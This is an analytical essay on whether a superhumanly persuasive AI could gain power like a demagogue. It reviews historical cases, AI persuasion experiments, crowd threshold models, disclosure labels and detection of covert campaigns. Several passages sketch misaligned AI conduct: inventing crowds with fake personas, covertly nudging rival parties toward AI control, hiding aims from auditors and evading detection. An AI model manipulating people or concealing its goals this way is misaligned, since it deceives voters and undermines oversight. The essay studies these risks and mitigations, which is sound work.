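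A backlash limits a broadcaster more than it limits someone who can choose an audience. The Nazis could not stop people in tolerant towns from hearing a national broadcast. An AI in private conversations could give a prejudiced message only to people who seemed likely to welcome it, and tell everyone else something different. This would avoid some of the backlash from people who did not share the prejudice, though it would not make anyone newly prejudiced.

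The studies provide less evidence about whether a much better persuader could make up for a missing crisis, because none of them covers a very skilled speaker in a contented country. This gap is better evidence that few people have tried, or that historians have seldom written about those who did, than that it cannot be done, as defenders of the structural view sometimes conclude.

### From human speakers to an AI

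All of this research concerns speeches and broadcasts, in which one person addresses many who cannot reply. Hitler's rallies drew about 15,000 people on average. A listener with a doubt about his economic policy had no chance to raise it, whereas an AI in conversation can ask what the doubt is and respond to it. The Rwandan evidence suggests that much of the radio's effect came through conversation, since people who had heard the broadcasts talked to others. The small effect of Hitler's speeches is therefore a poor guide to what the same number of hours of private conversation might achieve.

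The studies also did not vary the speaker's skill. Selb and Munzert compared places that Hitler visited with places he did not, which measures the effect of more exposure to the same speaker. Even if more exposure has no effect, a more skilled speaker might still persuade voters. Or voters may not respond to any speaker, as the structural view roughly implies for a prosperous country. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to compare a brilliant speaker with a dull one in the same conditions. Even then, both speakers would be human, so any estimate for an AI would have to extend the trend beyond the data.

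Another problem is that researchers study Hitler and RTLM because of what happened, and seldom study agitators who failed. If crises were necessary, we would expect every successful demagogue to have had one. But we would expect the same if nearly all demagogues had one, including those who failed.

Suppose historians found 20 demagogues who took power, all during a crisis, and 200 who tried and failed. If 180 of the failures also happened during a crisis, 200 of the 220 attempts took place in one. Even if crises made no difference, there would be about a 14 percent chance that all 20 successes would fall among those 200. If only 40 of the failures happened during a crisis, chance could not plausibly explain the pattern. The successes are the same in both examples, so studying them alone, however closely, would never show which was true.

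Charles Coughlin and Oswald Mosley both had a crisis and plenty of grievances to work with in the 1930s, but neither had much success in elections. Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had a weekly radio audience in the tens of millions during the Depression, far larger than Hitler's audience before 1933. In 1936 he backed a third-party candidate for president, William Lemke, who won about 2 percent of the vote. Mosley, a gifted speaker and former government minister, founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932, when nearly three million people in Britain were unemployed. His party never won a seat in Parliament. These failures count against the idea that a crisis and a good speaker are enough. They are less useful for judging whether a crisis is necessary, because neither man was operating in good times.

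A proper comparison would begin with a list of everyone who founded a radical movement in a set of countries over several decades, whether or not they succeeded. Researchers would record the state of the economy, the grievances people expressed, the movement's members and money, and the founder's skill as a speaker. They would have to judge that skill from accounts written before the outcome was known, because a man who has taken over a country is likely to seem a great orator in hindsight. The list would help test Alexander's claim that there was only one Hitler because his skill was so rare, by showing how many equally admired speakers failed in the same conditions.

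The roughly seventy-three *völkisch* groups in Germany after the First World War would make a useful smaller sample. They all faced the same crisis and much the same grievances, so differences in their growth would have to come from something else, such as their speakers, money or contacts. But comparing them could not show what the crisis added. That would require a comparison with movements in countries that had not lost a war, or with movements in the calmer late 1920s, when most of Germany's agitators were still making speeches but few people were voting for them.

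## Whether persuasion in conversation becomes collective action

Researchers who study AI persuasion can randomly assign people to better and worse persuaders, which historians cannot do. The participants in these experiments changed an opinion, signed a petition or gave away part of a small bonus. A demagogue needs thousands of people to act together, often making personal sacrifices. The two sides disagree about how well success at the smaller tasks predicts success at this larger one.

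### How AI beat champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 top competitive debaters. Every one of them had made the semifinals or better at a big international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for doing well against the AI. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. The whole project covered 18,978 conversations in four experiments.

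Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of these changes may be small, because someone who starts just below the midpoint of the scale needs to move only a little to count as a convert.

Talent made little difference among the humans. Before the main experiment, 1,154 ordinary people competed in a persuasion tournament. The best tenth or so later moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for a random group of online workers. Within each group, individuals typically differed from the average by less than one point after the researchers allowed for chance. The best single human reached an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. If charisma follows a bell curve, as Alexander supposes, the curve for short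 text conversations about policy is narrow, and a step or two along it would add very little persuasive effect.

The AI's advantage came mainly from writing more. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching may have helped slightly, but the improvement could have been chance. The researchers also restricted some of the AI models to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds, much like the debaters' own. The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, though the true difference could be up to about 1.7 points in either direction. The unrestricted AI had led the same debaters by 4.1 points.

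At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and at human speed about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted the results less well. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt the partner had lied. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people check what they hear, although participants had little reason to be careful when nothing depended on their answers.

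### Typing and speaking

An AI's ability to produce more words than a person might not help it on a podium. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, or 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at around 150. In the 14 minutes of a typical conversation, an orator could say 2,100 words, somewhat more than the roughly 1,800 in six of the AI's replies, and Hitler often spoke for two hours. The experiment therefore compares AI with skilled people who are slowed down by having to write, a handicap that a speaker in a hall does not have.

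An AI that speaks with people would keep some of its advantage, because it could cite a relevant statistic immediately. But people did not go to hear Hitler for the number of checkable claims he made. They sat among thousands of cheering people and could see that the others agreed. A private conversation can't show a listener that others agree, however well informed the persuader is.

Most of the AI's effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A single conversation rarely has an effect that lasts ten months, but members of a movement hear from its leaders and from one another every week. An AI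 could talk to people just as often, but it is unknown whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or only restore it.

### Elections in three countries

People's views on policy may be easier to influence than their votes, since many have never thought much about policy questions. Hause Lin and colleagues therefore tested chatbots during real election campaigns, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. The chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States in 2024, and for the leading candidates in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

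The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the conversations lasted about six minutes. As CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale when they discussed policy. The pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. These effects are small compared with those in the policy experiments, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month.

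In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by up to 10 points. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told AFP in a report carried by Vanguard that about one in ten respondents in those countries, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day. He added that saying how one would vote is not the same as voting that way.

In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand points to how much American voters already knew as the reason for the smaller American effect. Both candidates had been famous for years, and the campaign coverage was intense, while a Canadian campaign begins only shortly before the vote. Polarization does not easily explain the difference, because Polish politics is bitterly divided too. Rand's explanation fits a further experiment in Massachusetts, where chatbots moved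 opinion by more than ten points on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably heard little about the proposal, but it also had no party label, so the result could be due to unfamiliarity, a lack of partisan loyalty, or both.

If Rand is right, an AI would have more influence over people's opinions of a new leader or party than of an established one. It would also have more influence in a crisis, when people face questions they have not considered before. This fits the structural view, although an AI could still change some minds without a crisis.

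### Signing and giving

The expert comparison takes some of its evidence on action from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with an AI that either argued for a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or child poverty, or discussed a neutral subject. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

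The AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4. Those who talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more on average, or 12p more when the bonus was at least £2. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised 3p per click, but this effect was not reliable when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

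The amounts were a little larger when AI competed with professional fundraisers. For the experiment with the £1 bonus, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, these were the results:

| Persuader | Extra donation per person | Effect about 4.5 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | Not detectable |
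| AI | 21.3p | Not detectable |

People gave an average of 14.7p more after talking to the AI than after talking to the canvassers. More of them gave, and those who did gave larger amounts. However, the canvassers normally work face to face, and here they had to type. The experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so nobody knows whether the canvassers would also have tied with one. In the later test, participants were offered another £1, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any measurable influence on what they did with it.

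In the second petition experiment, an AI told to supply facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It added 16.2 points to the signing rate, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine all the strategies, such as asking people to plan exactly when they would act. So the quantity of information, which gave AI its lead over the debaters, seems to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their minds.

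Hackenburg and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the two kinds of effect, 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. This is weaker evidence than the figures suggest, because with only eight strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

People who had not supported the petition changed their opinions most, but the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI seeking followers would therefore do better to target people who were already sympathetic. The Internet Research Agency did something similar when it invited angry Americans to rallies, and the finding fits the view that persuaders put existing agreement to use. It also means that AI could increase political action in a country without changing its opinion polls. But signing a petition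 is quick and safe, so the finding may not apply to action that takes more effort or puts people in danger.

### Getting people to talk

All these participants were paid for their time. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people to reply, which American campaigns have found difficult. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic consulting firm Vector Political, told CBS News before the 2026 midterm elections that the firm's AI agents had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or about 1.7 per 100. The proportion of voters who replied could be higher than these rates if some people received several texts.

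If one in 25 of Vector's 35,000 contacts changed their voting intention, as in the American experiment, that would be about 1,400 people, or one for every 2,100 texts. That could matter in a very close race. But those who reply are probably unusual, and may already favour the candidate or simply enjoy an argument. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the industry expect a revolution, while others think texts are an annoying and limited tool that AI will not improve.

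Santalucia said that 10 to 20 percent of the few who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be 3,500 to 7,000 of Vector's contacts. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it is consistent with the evidence that a small minority will talk to a chatbot for a very long time. Some campaigns receive a score from 0 to 100 for how warmly each voter responded to the AI, and use it to decide whom to contact again. Parsi planned to have human volunteers telephone voters after the chatbot conversation. In this arrangement, the AI finds sympathetic people and an organization tries to turn them into supporters.

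The first results published after the elections of 3 November describe how people used chatbots but don't establish whether anyone voted differently. For CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), Princeton researchers had 167 users in five states with close Senate races put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts. When asked whom a user should have voted for, given one priority such as the cost of living, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election.

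Chatbots recommended candidates much more often in freer conversations. *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic article in Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users in the weeks before the vote. Of these users, 36 percent asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79 percent of conversations and Anthropic's Claude in 40 percent. The Princeton team sent fixed questions, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The article also cites an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information during the campaign.

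Eight percent is about 20 million people, hundreds of times the number of conversations Vector reported, and they chose to use the chatbot. Most were probably looking for basic facts, and advice that matches candidates to a voter's own priorities is not an attempt to change those priorities. But reach looks like a much less serious problem for a chatbot that people already consult than for one that has to start conversations by text message.

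One experiment used no paid participants. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users award a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short summary of the project, reports deltas for 9 to 18 percent of the AI comments, depending on how the team produced them, compared with 3 percent of human comments. The forum's users apparently never suspected that an AI wrote the comments.

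These figures deserve little weight. The 3 percent is the rate for ordinary forum comments, many of them hasty, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. They commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because those posts were later deleted. If none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the average AI success rate falls from about 15 percent to under 7. People on this forum have also asked for counterarguments, and they give up nothing by awarding a delta. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, it was widely condemned for deceiving users and experimenting on them without their consent. The team decided not to publish a full paper, so other researchers cannot properly check the results.

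### Why averages predict crowds badly

Even an AI that reached everyone might fail to produce a crowd, because people often decide whether to act by watching what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in his imagined crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, so someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

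Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, and the riot would end there. Granovetter noted that a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

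The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference that no survey would detect. A persuader can also lower the average a great deal without getting anyone else to riot. Suppose an AI talks to the 50 most reluctant people in the second crowd and lowers each of their thresholds by 20. The average falls by 10, and there is still only one rioter. If the AI instead lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, the average falls by 0.01 and everyone joins.

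Larger crowds can have the same sort of tipping point. In this example, thresholds are percentages of the crowd and follow a bell curve:

| Average threshold | Standard deviation (spread) | Share of the crowd that joins |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 12 points | 0.2% |
| 30% | 12 points | 0.7% |
| 25% | 12 points | 4% |
| 24% | 12 points | Nearly everyone |
| 25% | 13 points | Nearly everyone |

Lowering the average threshold for joining from 35 to 30 percent has little effect, but lowering it from 25 to 24 brings out almost the whole crowd. A slightly wider spread of thresholds has the same effect even if the average stays the same, because more people are willing to join early.

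An average shift of 14 points on an attitude scale is therefore a poor guide to whether a protest will follow. The experiments did not measure thresholds, and someone can agree completely with a cause yet refuse to march until half the town does. Someone who fears an AI demagogue can point out that, under the model, one well-chosen conversation might be enough. A sceptic can answer that the AI would have to know which one, when people often do not know their own thresholds and a rumour or a line of police can change them all in a minute.

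### What people hide

People who keep their views to themselves make crowds still harder to predict. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misrepresent what they want because of how others or the authorities might react. His *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies the idea to the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. Many people had disliked their governments for years but pretended otherwise, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. Once a few protested in public without disaster, others found it safer to join, which encouraged still more.

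About 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the security forces let them pass. The crowds grew over the following weeks, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kuran cites a survey from early 1990 that asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so soon, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

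When many people hide the same wish, they need to discover one another, and a persuader does not have to change their opinions. Private conversations with an AI might reveal what they want, since some people tell a machine things they would not tell a neighbour. Santalucia described a woman who, after more than half an hour of texting with a campaign's AI agent, wrote about her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone the story. An AI that had such conversations with millions of people could gather more information about their hidden preferences than the government or any polling company has.

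Even if the AI knew that many people privately agreed, it would have to make that agreement public in a form that people believed. It might also find less to reveal in a country where people can speak without much risk, although Kuran argues that social pressure leads people to hide their views in democracies too. The AI could also mistake politeness for agreement, since people who want to end an argument may say they agree and then stay at home. East Germans also needed a reason to think that protest had become less dangerous. They had one because the Soviet Union had become unwilling to rescue its allies' governments, a change that private conversation could not have produced.

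### Private promises and invented crowds

A private conversation can lower one person's threshold for joining, but other people can't see the change. An AI could get around this by collecting conditional promises. It would ask each person how many others would have to join before they did, and announce a date only when enough people had agreed. In Granovetter's second crowd, each of the 100 people would join if the other 99 did, so an organizer who could arrange this would get everyone to join without changing anyone's threshold. Crowdfunding sites collect money on the same principle.

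The method depends more on trust than on eloquence. Participants would have to believe the AI's count and expect strangers to keep promises that nobody can enforce. Members of a union branch or a church can judge from years of acquaintance whether the others will keep their promises, which is one reason existing organizations are useful to a persuader.

The AI could also lie about how many people are taking part. In the stalled crowd, one invented rioter would be enough. The two people with a threshold of 2 would believe that two people were already rioting and join in, and from then on the real number of rioters would be enough to bring in everyone else. Coordinated AI personas could invent thousands of participants, but the lie would fail if turnout was as low as in Pensacola, and the people who did come would be harder to fool next time.

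Expecting a high turnout can even keep people away from a protest. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a pro-democracy march in 2016 and how many fellow students they expected to go. They then told a randomly chosen group how many actually planned to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. This is the opposite of the response assumed in a threshold model. The march was a mostly peaceful annual event, so students needed a crowd's protection less than rioters or East German protesters did. An AI would have to know whether the prospect of a large crowd would attract people or deter them before it decided whether to exaggerate turnout.

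Friends seem to matter most for keeping people involved. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), paid a random selection of Hong Kong students to attend the march in 2017. The payment made students more likely to protest again a year later, but only if enough of the people around them at university had also been paid. A persuader that recruited isolated individuals might therefore get them to one event but not the next. It could do better if it recruited whole circles of friends, just as the Nazis seem to have done better in towns with many clubs.

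The AI experiments are strong evidence about opinions, at least for text conversations with willing strangers, though most of the effect they measured was gone within a year. The evidence on small individual acts is narrower but still good. AI can get people to sign a petition or give a few pence, mainly when they already sympathize and are paid to listen. The experiments provide no estimate of AI's effect on strikes, dangerous protests or lasting membership of a movement. To get one, researchers would have to assign whole towns or workplaces to an AI campaign and leave others alone, because randomly choosing individuals cannot show what happens when people see their neighbours act.

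## Whether rivals, institutions and other AIs would cancel the advantage

Even a trial that assigned whole towns to an AI campaign would not test how the campaign fares against opposition if nobody in those towns campaigned against it. Outside an experiment, other parties, governments, journalists and AI systems would try to stop an AI persuader or outdo it. If they succeeded, even a large advantage in persuasion might bring very little power.

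### An efficient market for power

The friend whose objections prompted *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought there was something like an efficient market for power. When investors realize that a share is worth more than its price, they buy it until the price rises to match. Similarly, a new way of gaining power may lose its value once people copy it, outlaw it or organize against it.

Britain reacted to Oswald Mosley's fascists roughly as this theory predicts. His followers marched in black uniforms until the Public Order Act of 1936 banned political uniforms and gave the police more control over marches. The movement lost much of its spectacle within five years of its founding.

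The essay replies that the market has failed before, against politicians of genius in troubled times. But this makes crisis a condition again, because if every known failure happened in troubled times, the record gives no reason to expect one in quiet times. The essay also answers that an AI could wait for trouble or cause it, but in both cases the AI still needs some trouble to exploit.

The reply does raise a possibility that the structural theories mostly neglect. A crisis may help a demagogue more by weakening or dividing the people who would resist him than by making audiences receptive. In April 1932 the German government recognized the threat from the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, and banned it. Two months later a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban because he wanted Hitler to tolerate his government.

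If that is how crises help demagogues, an AI might not need one if it could move faster than its opponents or hide from them. If its following doubled every month, it would be four times its original size after two months and 64 times after six. No movement can keep doubling for long, but a delay of a few months could make the opponents' response too late.

### What opposing messages do

For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and students different combinations of arguments for and against limiting urban growth and letting an extremist group hold a rally. Competition between the arguments changed their effect but did not eliminate it, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. So a rival could not neutralize a persuasive AI just by repeating a weak reply.

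Real campaigns seem to persuade hardly anyone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 US field experiments. Its best estimate is that a visit, phone call or piece of mail in the last two months before a general election has no effect on which candidate people choose. The average effect in the earlier experiments it reviews would mean persuading about one voter in 800.

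The experiments rule out the explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out. The campaigns contacted randomly selected voters, and their opponents did not know who these voters were, so the opponents could not have targeted those voters with a reply while leaving the comparison group alone.

Kalla and Broockman think voters are hard to move because they have already heard what they want to know about the candidates and can choose by party. Competition is part of this explanation, because the news media and both campaigns provide the information. But it limits a persuader by leaving little to add, not by answering each message.

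Persuasion worked better where voters lacked a party label, time or a relevant fact:

- **No party label.** In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, all the candidates belonged to the same party. Canvassers raised support for one of them by about 11 percentage points. Campaigns also had clear effects on ballot measures.
- **An early start.** In late summer 2016, conversations on the doorstep raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by about six points. The effect had gone by election day, and the same canvassing had no effect when the organization repeated it in the autumn.
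- **A fact that voters had missed.** In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them had not realized that their Republican senator did not consistently agree with them, and the letters changed some of their votes.

An AI promoting a new movement would be more like a candidate in a primary, because few voters would have a settled view of the movement. But many would be loyal to the parties it opposed. That loyalty protects a country, but it can weaken, and Selb and Munzert count voters' detachment from the established parties among the causes of Nazi success.

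An AI could also look for persuadable voters more cheaply than any campaign in these studies. A short summary of Kalla and Broockman (2017) reports that one organization used early experiments to decide whom to visit, and that in one state this won it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than polls, experience and intuition would have. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, but an AI that kept a record of its conversations could run them continually. The gain is uncertain, though, because the organization did not choose whom to visit at random when it used those results, and the full article warns that the few positive results so close to an election could be flukes.

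The chatbot experiments mostly took place without an opposing campaign on the same issue, which probably helped their effects to last. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The canvassers' effect in Ohio disappeared within about two months, during an election campaign. The comparison is loose, because the canvassers discussed candidates and the chatbots discussed policies. Most canvassing experiments also measured the effect of a single contact, so they are weak evidence about an AI that talks to the same person every day.

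### Equal AIs, unequal AIs and AIs with a common aim

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that access to the most capable AI could come to decide contests of persuasion. A campaign with that access might beat a rival that had a stronger case or more talented people. The rival would need a comparable AI of its own, because training its people would not easily close the gap. Even elite debaters who had received coaching did not catch up with an unrestricted AI.

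Whether comparable AIs would cancel out depends on whom they reach as well as on how good they are. Suppose that parties A and B each have an AI that moves a listener 10 points towards its party, and that the effects simply add up:

| Situation | Average shift towards A |
|---|---|
| Both AIs reach everyone | 0 |
| Both reach everyone, but A's AI moves people 12 points | 2 |
| A's AI reaches 60% of people and B's reaches 30% | 3 |
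| Each AI reaches a different half of the country | 0, but the halves end up 20 points further apart |

In this example, a party gains more from having twice its rival's reach than from having an AI that is 20% more persuasive. So a company that already has hundreds of millions of users would be hard to match, even with an equally good model.

In the last row, which matters most for the comparison with demagogues, the average has not changed, but each party has a more committed half of the country to recruit from. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who fought each other in the streets, together won more than half the seats in the Reichstag. Their rivalry did not cancel their effects on German democracy, because no majority was possible without one of them.

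Some evidence suggests that opposing AIs can help people find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of AI models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not see. Judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. But each question had a correct answer, and software confirmed which quotations came from the text. Political arguments seldom have a correct answer or quotations checked in this way. An AI that is free to lie can also raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it can lower it.

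A debate also requires an AI willing to expose its rival and able to see what the rival has said. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that either can be assumed. An official watching two trusted AIs contradict each other might become suspicious of both, but might also pick a favourite or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary error.

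AIs that work for rival parties might share an aim. Suppose both parties rent the same model, and it argues capably for each on taxes and immigration. If it also nudged both towards letting AI systems run more of the government, neither party would fall behind the other, so neither would have an obvious reason to investigate. Competition between the parties protects voters only on questions where the parties' AIs have different aims.

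Governments could make such cooperation harder. The same essay suggests having AIs with conflicting goals check one another and preventing copies of a model from sharing a large memory across departments. These measures would probably help most if the models came from different companies, since copies of one model may share a hidden aim without communicating.

People can also influence what AIs say. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found in 2026 that chatbots had almost no information about his election. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that it would list the race. Consultants now advise candidates to improve their websites and make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, because chatbots draw on these sources.

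Jordan Haines, whose team at the liberal-leaning organization Run for Something built a tool to track what chatbots say about candidates, believes that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers. His example involves filling a gap in the chatbots' information, which is much easier than changing a model's aims. Rivals can still respond by adding material that each other's supporters will encounter. But a well-funded campaign can add more, and an AI that writes convincing web pages could influence other companies' chatbots in the same way.

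### Labels, stated intentions and distrust

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. If people discounted what an AI told them, this rule would weaken AI persuaders wherever it applied.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notice on the screen varied:

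| What participants saw | Average change towards the campaign's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, with the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and conceal this goal | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because it told people nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 percent of participants knew they had talked to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result for written messages, which moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points. Nearly everyone who saw a label saying that an AI or a human wrote the message believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far their opinions moved.

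Learning the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect. It also made people think worse of the campaign's methods and support stronger penalties against it, so a campaign that had to admit what it was doing might lose more than the extra votes. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In an ordinary conversation, some would presumably have left after reading the notice, reducing the chatbot's influence further.

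Disclosure did less to protect shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's figure only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

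The notice shown to shoppers named the promoted books, while the British notice quoted an instruction to hide the chatbot's goal, which is evidence of bad faith. Shoppers are also used to advertising and lose little by taking a sponsored book. The results therefore need not conflict. The true effect of the "Sponsored" labels could also have been a reduction of as much as 12 percentage points.

A rule that required chatbots to disclose their purpose would work better against human campaigns than against an AI with aims of its own. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the disclosure depends on what the organization running the chatbot reports, and they want the requirement to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could catch a campaign that lied about the instructions it gave its chatbot. But if the AI had acquired an aim that nobody gave it, users would not learn of that aim even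 if the company published its instructions truthfully.

General distrust of AI seems to offer little protection either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a 47-country survey published the same year by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, yet about two thirds used it regularly. Neither survey measured how people respond to a particular argument, but in the experiments, people who knew they were talking to a machine still changed their minds.

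Public distrust may lead persuaders to hide their use of AI. Marketplace reports that campaigns are using AI more but talking about it less, and cites a summer 2026 survey in which 87 percent of campaigns and strategists said they used it. An openly AI-led movement would probably have to overcome public distrust from the start, but a chatbot that people consult in private, or a human proxy who delivers speeches written by an AI, might never provoke it.

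### Noticing a campaign that nobody has announced

Rivals and institutions can push back only against something they have noticed. Demagogues had to be conspicuous, because they needed crowds to know where to go. An AI that works through private conversations or advice to officials has no such need:

| Route to power | What outsiders can see | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A mass movement | Rallies, members and donations | Journalists, rival parties and the police |
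| Private conversations | Very little, unless users publish them | The company that holds the records |
| Advice to officials | The decision, but often not the advice | Colleagues, and auditors who can read the advice |

Individuals are bad at recognizing this kind of influence. When the chatbot in the shopping experiments tried to persuade people openly, only 22.3 percent of them said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told it to conceal its intent, the share fell to 14.6 percent. Salvi and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 10 percent also reported bias when the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. A complaint about the secretive chatbot would therefore be hard to distinguish from the complaints people make even when the chatbot describes the books neutrally.

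A company that compared many conversations could do better. With about 700 users of the secretive chatbot and 700 of the neutral one, it would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 10 to 14.6 percent. But it would need a neutral chatbot for comparison and would have to want to find out. An outside investigator would need access to the company's records, which could be incomplete or false if the company or its own AI was behind the campaign.

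Hiding also makes a persuader weaker. The open chatbot got 61.2 percent of people to choose a sponsored book, 39 points more than the search engine did. The secretive one got 40.7 percent, a lead of only 18 points. So the risk of detection can limit an AI even if nobody ever catches it. But 18 points is still a large effect, and a persuader that could repeat it over many decisions might accept the loss.

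False advice to an official is harder to spot because it looks like the accurate advice that came before it, but officials do not have to check everything, which would slow them down. If 10 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations were manipulative, auditors who examined 200 of the 1,000 at random would have about an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 10. They would also have to recognize it as manipulative, perhaps by asking people who had never used that AI to research the same question independently.

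### How to tell whether detection works

The number of influence campaigns that investigators have exposed is weak evidence of how good they are at finding them. Ten exposed campaigns could be ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand. The Internet Research Agency's rallies are well known because investigators eventually found out who was behind them, and a campaign that stayed hidden would not be counted.

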